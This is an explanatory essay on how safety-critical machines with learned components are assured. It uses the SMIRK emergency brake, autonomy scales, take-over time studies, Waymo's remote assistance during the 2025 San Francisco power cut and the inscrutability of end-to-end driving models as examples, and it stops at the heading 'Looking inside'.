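# Autonomy and Inscrutability in Safety-Critical Machine Learning

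## How safety-critical machines are shown to be safe

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or do other serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, radiotherapy machines and car brakes. Engineers have become very good at making them. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could take a commercial jet flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

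Most methods for showing that a machine is safe date from a time when people wrote every rule it followed and stayed close by to take over. Newer machines increasingly contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, and some work with nobody ready to step in. Examples range from a driverless car in public traffic to a robot arm that works beside a factory worker and a robot that helps a frail person at home. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same humanoid robot could work in a factory or a retirement home, with different hazards in each.

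The basic vocabulary is easier to learn on a simpler device, the automatic emergency brake, which detects an obstacle ahead of a car and brakes without waiting for the driver. Carmakers now fit it to nearly all new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, a version that brakes for pedestrians, and published its safety documentation in full. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers insist that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. It is therefore weak evidence about safety on real roads, but an unusually open example of how to show that a system is safe.

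### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the core terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how often people are exposed to the danger, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

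ISO/IEC define a hazard as any potential source of harm, while Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reserve the word for a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. The narrower sense is more useful to an engineer because it identifies what someone has to address. SMIRK has two hazards. It may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard when no pedestrian is there, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated each hazard's severity and its controllability, a term from car safety engineering for how likely the people involved are to avoid harm once a hazardous event has begun. They rated a missed pedestrian very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking slightly less severe and much less controllable, because a driver cannot counteract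 a full brake that has already begun.

No machine is free of risk, so a machine is considered safe when its risk is tolerable, meaning that society accepts that level of risk in a given context. Engineers cannot calculate that level from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold improvement on human drivers would fall far short, because Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and 320 due to driverless cars would be a disaster. A similar argument arose over emergency braking in November 2026, when the US car-safety regulator proposed giving carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet tougher rules. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the regulator wants the time for testing and refinement, and that a road-safety group answered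 that the delay endangers all road users.

Where a risk is too high, ISO/IEC prescribe an order for reducing it. Designers first change the machine itself, such as by making a robot arm too slow and light to injure anyone. They then add barriers and other protective devices, and finally provide warnings and instructions. Changes to the machine come first because protective devices fail or people get around them, and users do not always follow instructions.

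The more harm a failure could cause, the more dependable a safety function has to be. Engineers grade the required dependability from 1 to 4, and call this grade the safety integrity level. The National Academies suggest level 1 for traffic lights at a junction and level 4 for the computers that steer an aircraft. A higher level usually means more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on design and operation.

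### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance means justifying, with argument and evidence, the claim that a system will fail dangerously no more often than a stated bound. Making a system more reliable does not assure it unless someone can defend such a bound. Bloomfield and Rushby roughly match weak assurance to a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest assurance to one in a million and strong assurance to one in a billion. They call these allocations speculative, and place the lower integrity levels of existing standards in the weak-to-modest range. Commercial aircraft need strong assurance, because they are allowed at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. No feasible amount of testing can establish that rate by itself, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the design works.

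They set out that understanding in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The argument divides one main claim into smaller and smaller claims, until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result, a proof or a log. SMIRK's safety case, which covers only its learned component, follows a University of York method that requires 34 documents and data sets. The case was large even though Borg and colleagues had restricted the system to near-ideal conditions to keep the work manageable.

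### The "4+1" principles

Software standards for aircraft, railways and cars differ in their terms and requirements. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argue that these standards share a few common principles. Four are about the software, and a fifth, numbered "4+1", is about how confident anyone needs to be in the other four. They had ordinary software in mind, where a reader can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, which isn't possible with a learned component.

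Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. Some infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients, had a fault known as key bounce: the software registered one keystroke as several, so an entry of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. A general requirement that the software be "correct" would probably not have revealed this hazard. One established method is the hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what might happen if each of the system's outputs were late, wrong or missing. Asking these questions about an emergency brake's signal identifies both of SMIRK's hazards.

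Designers must then preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them into more detailed ones (Principle 2). In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had started with a sound requirement that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, must not deploy before it is on the ground. They had translated "on the ground" into sensor readings. The spoilers needed either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers needed the weight. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with weight on only one gear, and the wheel on that side slid over the water without spinning up. The software did what its detailed requirements prescribed, the pilots could not override it, and two of the 70 people on board died. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls this kind of difference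 between what designers intend and what they specify a semantic gap.

To keep the meaning of requirements from shifting as they are broken down, developers can record which higher requirement each detailed one serves and why, and have reviewers inspect the chain. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements. The detector must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision, and it must reject false input that does not resemble the training data. They also set numerical limits, including a miss rate of no more than 7 percent within 50 metres. A formal inspection added two requirements, that detection work regardless of the pedestrian's size in the image and regardless of the pedestrian's appearance. Even so, the meaning shifted slightly. "Brake for nothing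 but a pedestrian" became "reject what does not look like the training data", and a separate cap on false detections covers only part of the difference.

Principle 3, that the software must satisfy its requirements, seems obvious but is not always met. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software shut down the descent engines too early, and investigators found that the tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. The lander's software had undergone too little fault injection, in which testers deliberately feed software corrupted or misleading signals and observe the response.

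Software can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement covers, so Principle 4 is that developers should find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design itself creates. In August 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur produced spurious warnings and dangerous autopilot activity. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years before, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But a restart cleared the record of the fault, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to the broken accelerometer. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned safely to Perth. The standard tool for finding such behaviour is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a design part by part, suppose that each part fails in each way they can think of, and work out what the rest of the system would then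 do.

Under the last principle, 4+1, the confidence required in the software depends on its share of the risk. On the Boeing 777, the primary flight computer is the single source of control, so its makers gave it triple redundancy and supplied mathematical proofs along with the tests. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one and fails in ways different enough to make it an independent backup. Such a backup is an engineering measure, and Hawkins and colleagues note that it lowers the confidence required in the software.

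### The machine's cycle and its learned parts

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous machine as repeating four steps of computation, labelled sense, understand, decide and act. In the first, instruments measure something, such as air pressure. In the second, software derives a more abstract quantity from the measurement, such as altitude, and adds it to a running model of the surroundings. The third step selects a course of action and the fourth carries it out. The cycle is also called a sensory-motor loop because the action changes the surroundings or the machine's place in them, which changes the next measurement.

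In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object. A conventional program then estimates the time to collision, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. If the estimate is under four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, the four-second threshold for a stationary pedestrian is a distance of about 78 metres. If the network detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and hand-written rules check for implausible detections such as flying pedestrians. When the combined confidence is high enough, another conventional program sends the brake signal.

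A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million of them, arranged in 191 layers. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets their values. In supervised learning, the method used for this detector, engineers gather examples and label each with the right answer. Here the examples were simulated road scenes, and the answer was a box around the pedestrian. The program runs a few images through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates what small change to each parameter would reduce the error. It makes those changes and moves on to the next images. Borg and colleagues used batches of eight images and went through the whole collection ten times. The deciding stage can also be learned, often through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training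 favours those that earn a higher numerical reward.

The examples thus take the place of a written specification. But Rueß and Burton note that the search for good parameters can end in a mediocre solution, and that the finished network may get even its training examples wrong. People still make choices that affect safety. SMIRK's detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the team set the cut-off at 0.448 to hold false detections to about one per thousand images. A lower cut-off would detect more pedestrians but also produce more false detections.

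To find out whether a network handles new input, engineers test it on examples they kept out of training. SMIRK's developers trained the detector on three simulated figures, two men and a woman. Engineers from another company then tested it on three others, including a child. Success on the new figures is evidence that the network generalises, at least among the eight figures in one simulator's catalogue.

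### Three assumptions

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering rests on three assumptions, the first of which is that there is a responsible human to fall back on. SMIRK explicitly relies on this assumption, since the high controllability of a missed pedestrian depends entirely on a driver who is ready to brake. Emergency braking already strains the assumption because the system has to react faster than any human can.

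Testing also depends on deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same output. Without it, a test that passed might fail on the next run, and engineers could not reliably reproduce a fault to repair it. Ordinary software can be non-deterministic too. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of vehicle acceleration software that found possible race conditions, where the result depends on which of several parallel processes reads a sensor first, and judged the program untestable. They hold that AI systems lose testability because they admit non-determinism, but a trained network whose parameters no longer change will normally give the same answer to the same image. The larger problem is that a slightly different image may get a completely different answer, so a passed test on one image is little evidence of how the network will handle similar ones.

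The remaining assumption is a well-defined operating context. For cars, engineers write it down as an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work safely. SMIRK's is a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. London's driverless Docklands Light Railway works in a setting nearly as orderly and has run for years with a good safety record. Signals control every train, and physical barriers keep people off the tracks, whereas a driverless car has no such barriers. A factory can train the person beside the robot arm and prescribe procedures and protective equipment. ISO/IEC observe that these controls may be missing in a private home, where a frail resident may be unable to understand the danger.

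## Autonomy: what is lost when no human is in control

Autonomy removes the first of those assumptions, that a responsible human can step in. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu et al., 2025) defines autonomy broadly as a system's capacity to accomplish objectives without human operational control. Safety calls for a narrower definition, under which a machine operates autonomously when no human is ready and able to correct it in time to prevent harm. A sleeping passenger is not ready, and a passenger who is awake in a car without a steering wheel is not able. A remote worker who needs five seconds to respond may be both, but is too late to prevent a collision one second away.

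Whether a machine is autonomous under this definition depends on the harm in question, so the same machine can be autonomous with respect to one hazard but not another. SMIRK is autonomous during ghost braking, even though someone is at the wheel, but not when it misses a pedestrian.

### Automation, adaptiveness and intelligence

Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do. Cruise control automates a car's speed, but the driver can override it at any time, so it has almost no autonomy.

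Adaptiveness is the ability to keep working through uncertainty and change. Porter and colleagues' scale for it runs from systems that work only in a controlled, unchanging environment to systems that cope with unforeseen kinds of change and become more resilient over time. A drone that compensates for gusts of wind while its pilot watches is adaptive but not autonomous, while a driverless train on a fenced track is, roughly, autonomous but not adaptive.

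Intelligence is harder to define. Porter and colleagues take no position on whether machines really have it, and instead rate the range and complexity of a system's tasks. A program that predicts a patient's risk of complications after surgery may do sophisticated analysis, but it has little autonomy if a doctor makes every decision.

As well as correcting errors, a human in control makes the decisions that a goal leaves open. McDermid and colleagues give the example of driving from York to London, where a person works out most of the details on the way, using an understanding of the world acquired since childhood. Without a driver, the machine has to make those decisions. McDermid and colleagues consider this the most fundamental safety challenge of autonomous systems, and the use of machine learning a secondary, though very important, one.

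### One scale or eight

The best-known scale of autonomy is J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, which sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, although the car may give warnings or intervene briefly, as in emergency braking. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 it does all the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 system doesn't need one either, and it isn't restricted to a particular domain.

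For cars, this single number indicates how much the driver must do. The driver can stop watching at Level 3 and stop being available at Level 4. Porter and colleagues object that such scales combine several characteristics that can vary independently. Carmakers already use labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for systems that do not fit the scale neatly. Levels also differ between industries. A Level 3 car has a human to fall back on, while a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. A low level can also suggest a low risk even where the surroundings change quickly or the software has learned most of its behaviour from data.

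INSYTE instead rates a system on eight dimensions, each from 0 to 5, which allows 6<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.7 million, combinations. Two describe the system's design, two its tasks and two its surroundings. The last two describe its independence from people and distinguish intervention, where a human acts, from oversight, where a human watches.

| Level | Human intervention needed | Human oversight needed |
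|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continuous, or the system does not function | Continuous monitoring |
| 1 | Frequent, for adequate performance | Regular checks during operation |
| 2 | Occasional, for the best performance | Checks in exceptional cases, usually at the system's request |
| 3 | Minimal, and only for extended operation | Assessment after each mission |
| 4 | Only occasional, even for extended operation | Regular audits afterwards |
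| 5 | None in any intended setting | Review only after accidents and incidents |

A car that steers itself well but still legally requires an attentive driver may score high on independence from intervention and zero on independence from oversight. This combination is demanding for the driver, who has to watch constantly but has almost nothing to do.

The evidence for INSYTE is modest. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried it, two of them on robotaxis, and they assessed whether it was usable and useful, not whether its ratings predict accidents. The scales also measure how often people intervene, but not how long they have to do it. A machine that needs help once a year gets the same rating whether the helper has a minute or half a second, although the two cases differ greatly in safety.

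### How much the driver was worth

Car safety engineering includes a rough estimate of how likely people are to avoid harm when something goes wrong. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a road vehicle's electronics, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that make up more than about a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid harm, to C3, where they often cannot. As a guide, at least 99 percent of drivers or other people involved can avoid the harm at C1, at least 90 percent at C2, and fewer than 90 percent, possibly none, at C3.

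The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

A fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation is rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. If nearly every driver could avoid the harm, controllability is C1, the total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the requirement is ASIL B. Without a driver, and with nobody else able to prevent the harm, the same fault with the same consequences is rated C3, which raises the total to 10 and the requirement to ASIL D.

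From ASIL B to ASIL D, the standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures tightens from fewer than one in 10 million hours to fewer than one in 100 million. The share of single faults that the design must detect or tolerate rises from 90 to 99 percent. The allowed failure rate and the allowed share of uncovered faults therefore each fall tenfold. But if 99 of every 100 drivers avoid the harm, removing them could multiply the number of injuries by as much as 100. More rigorous development has to make up the difference, and nobody can say exactly how much a stricter design review lowers a failure rate.

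SMIRK's rating for a missed pedestrian would change in the same way, because in a driverless car only the pedestrian could avoid the collision, perhaps by jumping aside.

### Why supervising is not driving

Letting the machine drive while a person watches is a poor compromise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process control and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. Manual skills deteriorate without practice, so an operator who rarely takes control may be out of practice when an emergency requires it. If a computer makes a decision because it is faster or better than a person, the person cannot check that decision in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need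 a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

She also drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They noticed roughly 85 percent of these in the first half hour and roughly 75 percent in the second. People watching a reliable car face a similar task, with more tempting things to look at. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had been looking at a phone.

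A person who does notice a problem, or gets a warning, still needs time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured this in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), with 26 drivers in a simulated car going 70 miles an hour. The car prompted them to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds (about 144 metres at that speed) when only monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds (about 191 metres) when reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, or about 800 metres.

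Other experiments found faster responses. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds across experimental conditions. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. These figures probably overstate how well people take over. Most participants knew they were in an experiment about automated driving, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

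UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision, allows for drivers who respond slowly. After the car asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, at which a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour, at which it travels 361 metres. Ten seconds is enough for the median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment but not for the slowest, so the car must also be able to stop by itself.

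A Level 2 driver may get no warning, because a system that has misread the road often can't detect its error. The driver then has to notice the error, understand it and act before the car does harm.

### People at a distance

Companies that operate driverless cars usually have remote assistance staff, who respond to a car's requests for help or suggest a course but don't drive it continuously. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote assistance. In its reply, which his office published, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only give information or advice. If nobody responds to a truck's request, the truck should still be able to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway.

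Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, described the process in its reply. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software passes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent supplies information or proposes a path, for example around an obstacle. The car's software then checks the advice against current conditions and follows, delays or rejects it. The agent then waits for a request from another car. Nobody monitors a particular car continuously, and the car's software resolves most requests before an agent answers.

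The median one-way connection delay is about 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. But an agent also has to look at the scene and decide, so an answer takes seconds, and the same car travels 69 metres in five seconds. Waymo therefore says it does not design these requests to help avoid collisions, which the car has to do alone.

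Some companies give staff limited direct control of the car. Tesla said in its reply that staff may drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. Both are for recovering a car that has already stopped, so neither would help in an imminent crash.

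Only Waymo has published enough to estimate how many cars each agent serves. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, or fewer if some cars were parked. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the fleet had grown to 4,488 by November. With the same number of agents, the ratio would be about 64 cars per agent, but Waymo treats its actual ratios as confidential.

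All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders cannot place these cars on INSYTE's intervention scale. They are easier to place on the oversight scale. Level 2, where a human checks in exceptional cases, usually after a request from the system, closely fits Waymo's description.

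The companies also said that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The case shows that a car can fail to catch a remote worker's mistake, though not how often this happens.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its service was new (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025).

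Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some traffic signals had failed by noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions with failed signals while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

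Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. The "over 1,500" stalled robotaxis reported in some accounts, including the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, were stops, not cars. Waymo also cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. After more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully that day, so the driving software handled most junctions.

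Even so, the stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to SFCTA. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Standing still is usually a car's safe state, the condition it can enter after a fault without causing further harm, but not when the car is blocking an ambulance.

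A simple calculation shows how a pool of staff can fail this way. Suppose 70 agents were on duty, as in February, and each request took 30 seconds. They could answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars sent one request at the same moment, the last car would wait about six minutes, even if every agent ignored every other city. The real requests did not arrive all at once, and Waymo has not published their number or how long each took, but the queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

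On an ordinary day one agent can serve dozens of cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time. The power cut made hundreds of cars uncertain for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and independent backups like the one at Sizewell B are meant to guard against it. Waymo's remote staff were still working, but they were too busy to help because the power cut had made so many cars need them at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

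Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete, because the software's design created the demand that the company then failed to manage. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate remote operation.

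Waymo has since added alerts for a sudden rise in confirmation requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This second change makes a backlog less likely by reducing the human's part in the decision. Its effect on the safety of each crossing depends on how often the confirmations used to catch a mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

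Whether such a car is autonomous therefore depends on the danger. It is autonomous in an imminent collision, because no remote worker could answer in time, but not at a dark junction on a normal day, when it can wait a few seconds for a person to answer. On the evening of the power cut, nobody could correct the same cars with the same software in time, and some of them stood in the way of emergency crews. A state law passed in 2024 gave operators until July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. That is fast enough to help with most stopped cars, but a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in that time.

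## Inscrutability: what cannot be read from a learned model

If nobody can step in, confidence in a machine has to come from the machine itself. Engineers have usually gained that confidence by reading the design, but they can read very little of a learned model. A model is inscrutable when nobody can read its inner workings well enough to predict how it will behave on new inputs. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay from an AI-safety institute in California, quotes Blay Whitby, who called neural networks inscrutable in 1996. He meant that people can test such software on many cases and find that it works, but will typically never know exactly how.

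An engineer inspecting a component might ask what one of its parts does, why the component produced a certain output, and what it will do with an untried input. Assurance depends mostly on predicting behaviour on untried inputs, because a bound on failures is a claim about the future. A pedestrian detector in daily use will process millions of images that no tester showed it. Explaining a past output helps an accident investigator, and knowing what a part does helps with repairs, but neither supports a safety case unless it helps someone predict the component's behaviour. Engineers can predict how ordinary software will behave because they understand its design.

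### A braking rule and a pedestrian detector

SMIRK, the experimental emergency brake, contains both readable and unreadable software. A reviewer can trace its four-second rule, which starts the camera check, from the requirement to a line of code that compares two numbers. Anyone who reads that line can work out that at 50 kilometres an hour the check will start about 56 metres from a stationary pedestrian, even if nobody tested that speed. They can also foresee that the program needs a special case for an object that is not getting closer, because the program divides by the closing speed.

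No line of code in a learned detector implements the requirement to identify pedestrians. Nearly all of the detector's parameters contribute to every output, whether the image shows a child, a lamp post or an empty road. A reviewer can inspect the training data, the training procedure and the test results, but nobody can point to the parameters that detect pedestrians, or say which parameters would have to change for the detector to recognise someone in a wheelchair.

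Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to show that software does what its requirements prescribe, and also that everything else in it is harmless. For example, a program that needs one trigonometric function may include a whole mathematical library, and someone has to make sure that the rest of the library does no damage. Engineers cannot make this second check on a neural network, because nobody can tell which of its parts serve the requirement. If SMIRK's detector had come to rely on some quirk in how the simulator draws shadows, a reviewer could not find that out by reading the parameters. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about large AI models in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers discover what these models can do after training them, so a safety argument that depends on tracing each behaviour to a design decision cannot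 fully apply.

### Secrecy, randomness, size and the semantic gap

A learned model can be fully public and still be unreadable. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving model with 68 million parameters, along with its data, code, full training recipe and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failed ones. In simulation, the model outperformed two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a driving model about 150 times as large. Anyone can download KE:SAI's model and look at every number in it, and still be unable to say what it will do at an unfamiliar junction. The opposite is true of a company's secret hand-written program, which its makers can read but outsiders cannot.

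Randomness is also different from inscrutability. A fair die is random but well understood, since anyone can state the odds of each result. Alpamayo starts from random noise when it plans a path, but its output becomes repeatable once testers fix the random numbers. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) fixed them in *VLADriveBench* and fed the model its own text back as a check, and the predicted path did not change. They still needed a long series of experiments to find out what influenced the path.

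Size is harder to separate from inscrutability. MIRI asks whether a system with 100,000 logical rules would be clearer than a statistical model with 100,000 parts. It might not be for a single reader, and so many rules can interact in ways nobody foresees. But a team can divide up the reading because each rule means something by itself, whereas one parameter of a network means nothing apart from the others. Making a network smaller does not change this, as KE:SAI's model shows.

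The semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend and what they specify, can occur even in software that is completely readable. The braking software of the Airbus at Warsaw met its detailed requirements exactly, but the requirements were wrong. Conversely, someone could train a network to multiply two numbers, a task with a perfect specification, and have no idea how it multiplies them.

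Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, give three causes of the semantic gap in autonomous systems. The surroundings are too complex and changeable for anyone to describe in full, the system itself is complex and unpredictable, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. Machine learning lets developers supply examples instead of a specification, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, since someone then has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They illustrate the problem with a detector that gives an 83 percent probability of a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 percent in the next, where it rates a road sign as more likely, although a person could not tell the two frames apart. Inscrutability therefore makes a semantic gap harder to find, because a reviewer may notice a mismatch by reading written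 code but can find one in a learned model only by observing its behaviour.

### From separate stages to a single model

Driverless cars used to keep their learned parts in separate stages, and many still do. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes this modular design, in which one stage perceives the surroundings, another predicts what other road users will do, and another plans the car's path. Engineers define what passes between the stages, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. They can compare that list with what was on the road and test the planner on invented lists. After a car hits a pedestrian, they can find out whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and failed to brake.

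An end-to-end model is a single learned model that maps sensor data to movement with no separately specified stages. Training adjusts the whole model at once to produce good driving, so no quantity inside it has to represent a pedestrian. One advantage of this design is that the model can keep any detail that proves useful, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, while a list of objects leaves out details that may matter. *Alpamayo-R1* adds that the approach makes it easier to learn from very large amounts of data, but concedes that end-to-end models remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations.

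Tesla announced in its early 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driving software that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, described a network that takes in video, directions, sound and the car's own motion, and puts out the next steering and acceleration commands. The network can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo said that it trains its model end to end, but that the model still produces explicit objects and road features, which the company uses to check the car's behaviour as it drives.

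Intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, are more useful for understanding a self-driving car if the car plans its path from them. In a modular car, the planner uses only the object list, so errors in the list carry over into the driving. An end-to-end model may produce a similar list without using it to plan, so the list can be correct even when the path is wrong.

Robot makers have made a similar change with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) examines two of them, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Both combine a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, with an "action expert", a smaller network that turns random noise into a movement in several steps. In π0.5, the vision-language model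 has about 3 billion parameters and the action expert has 300 million. A conventional robot program calculates an object's position, the robot's joint angles and a path, each of which an engineer can inspect. In a vision-language-action model, only long lists of unlabelled numbers pass from one network to the other.

Alpamayo applies the same design to cars and adds written reasoning. Its vision-language model takes in the car's recent motion and images from several cameras, and writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck". The action expert then produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which define the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info* lists versions with 10 billion to 34 billion parameters. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, became available in August 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving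 Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, it takes in camera images from all around the car and can also output "meta-actions", short labels for manoeuvres.

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development* describes that largest version as a teacher, whose outputs developers use to train the smaller models that drive the car. The models must be smaller because a car has limited computing power and little time to respond, a problem that NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses. Anything researchers learn by studying the teacher therefore has to be tested again on the model that drives. NVIDIA (2026) has since adapted Alpamayo to mobile robots.

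### Looking inside

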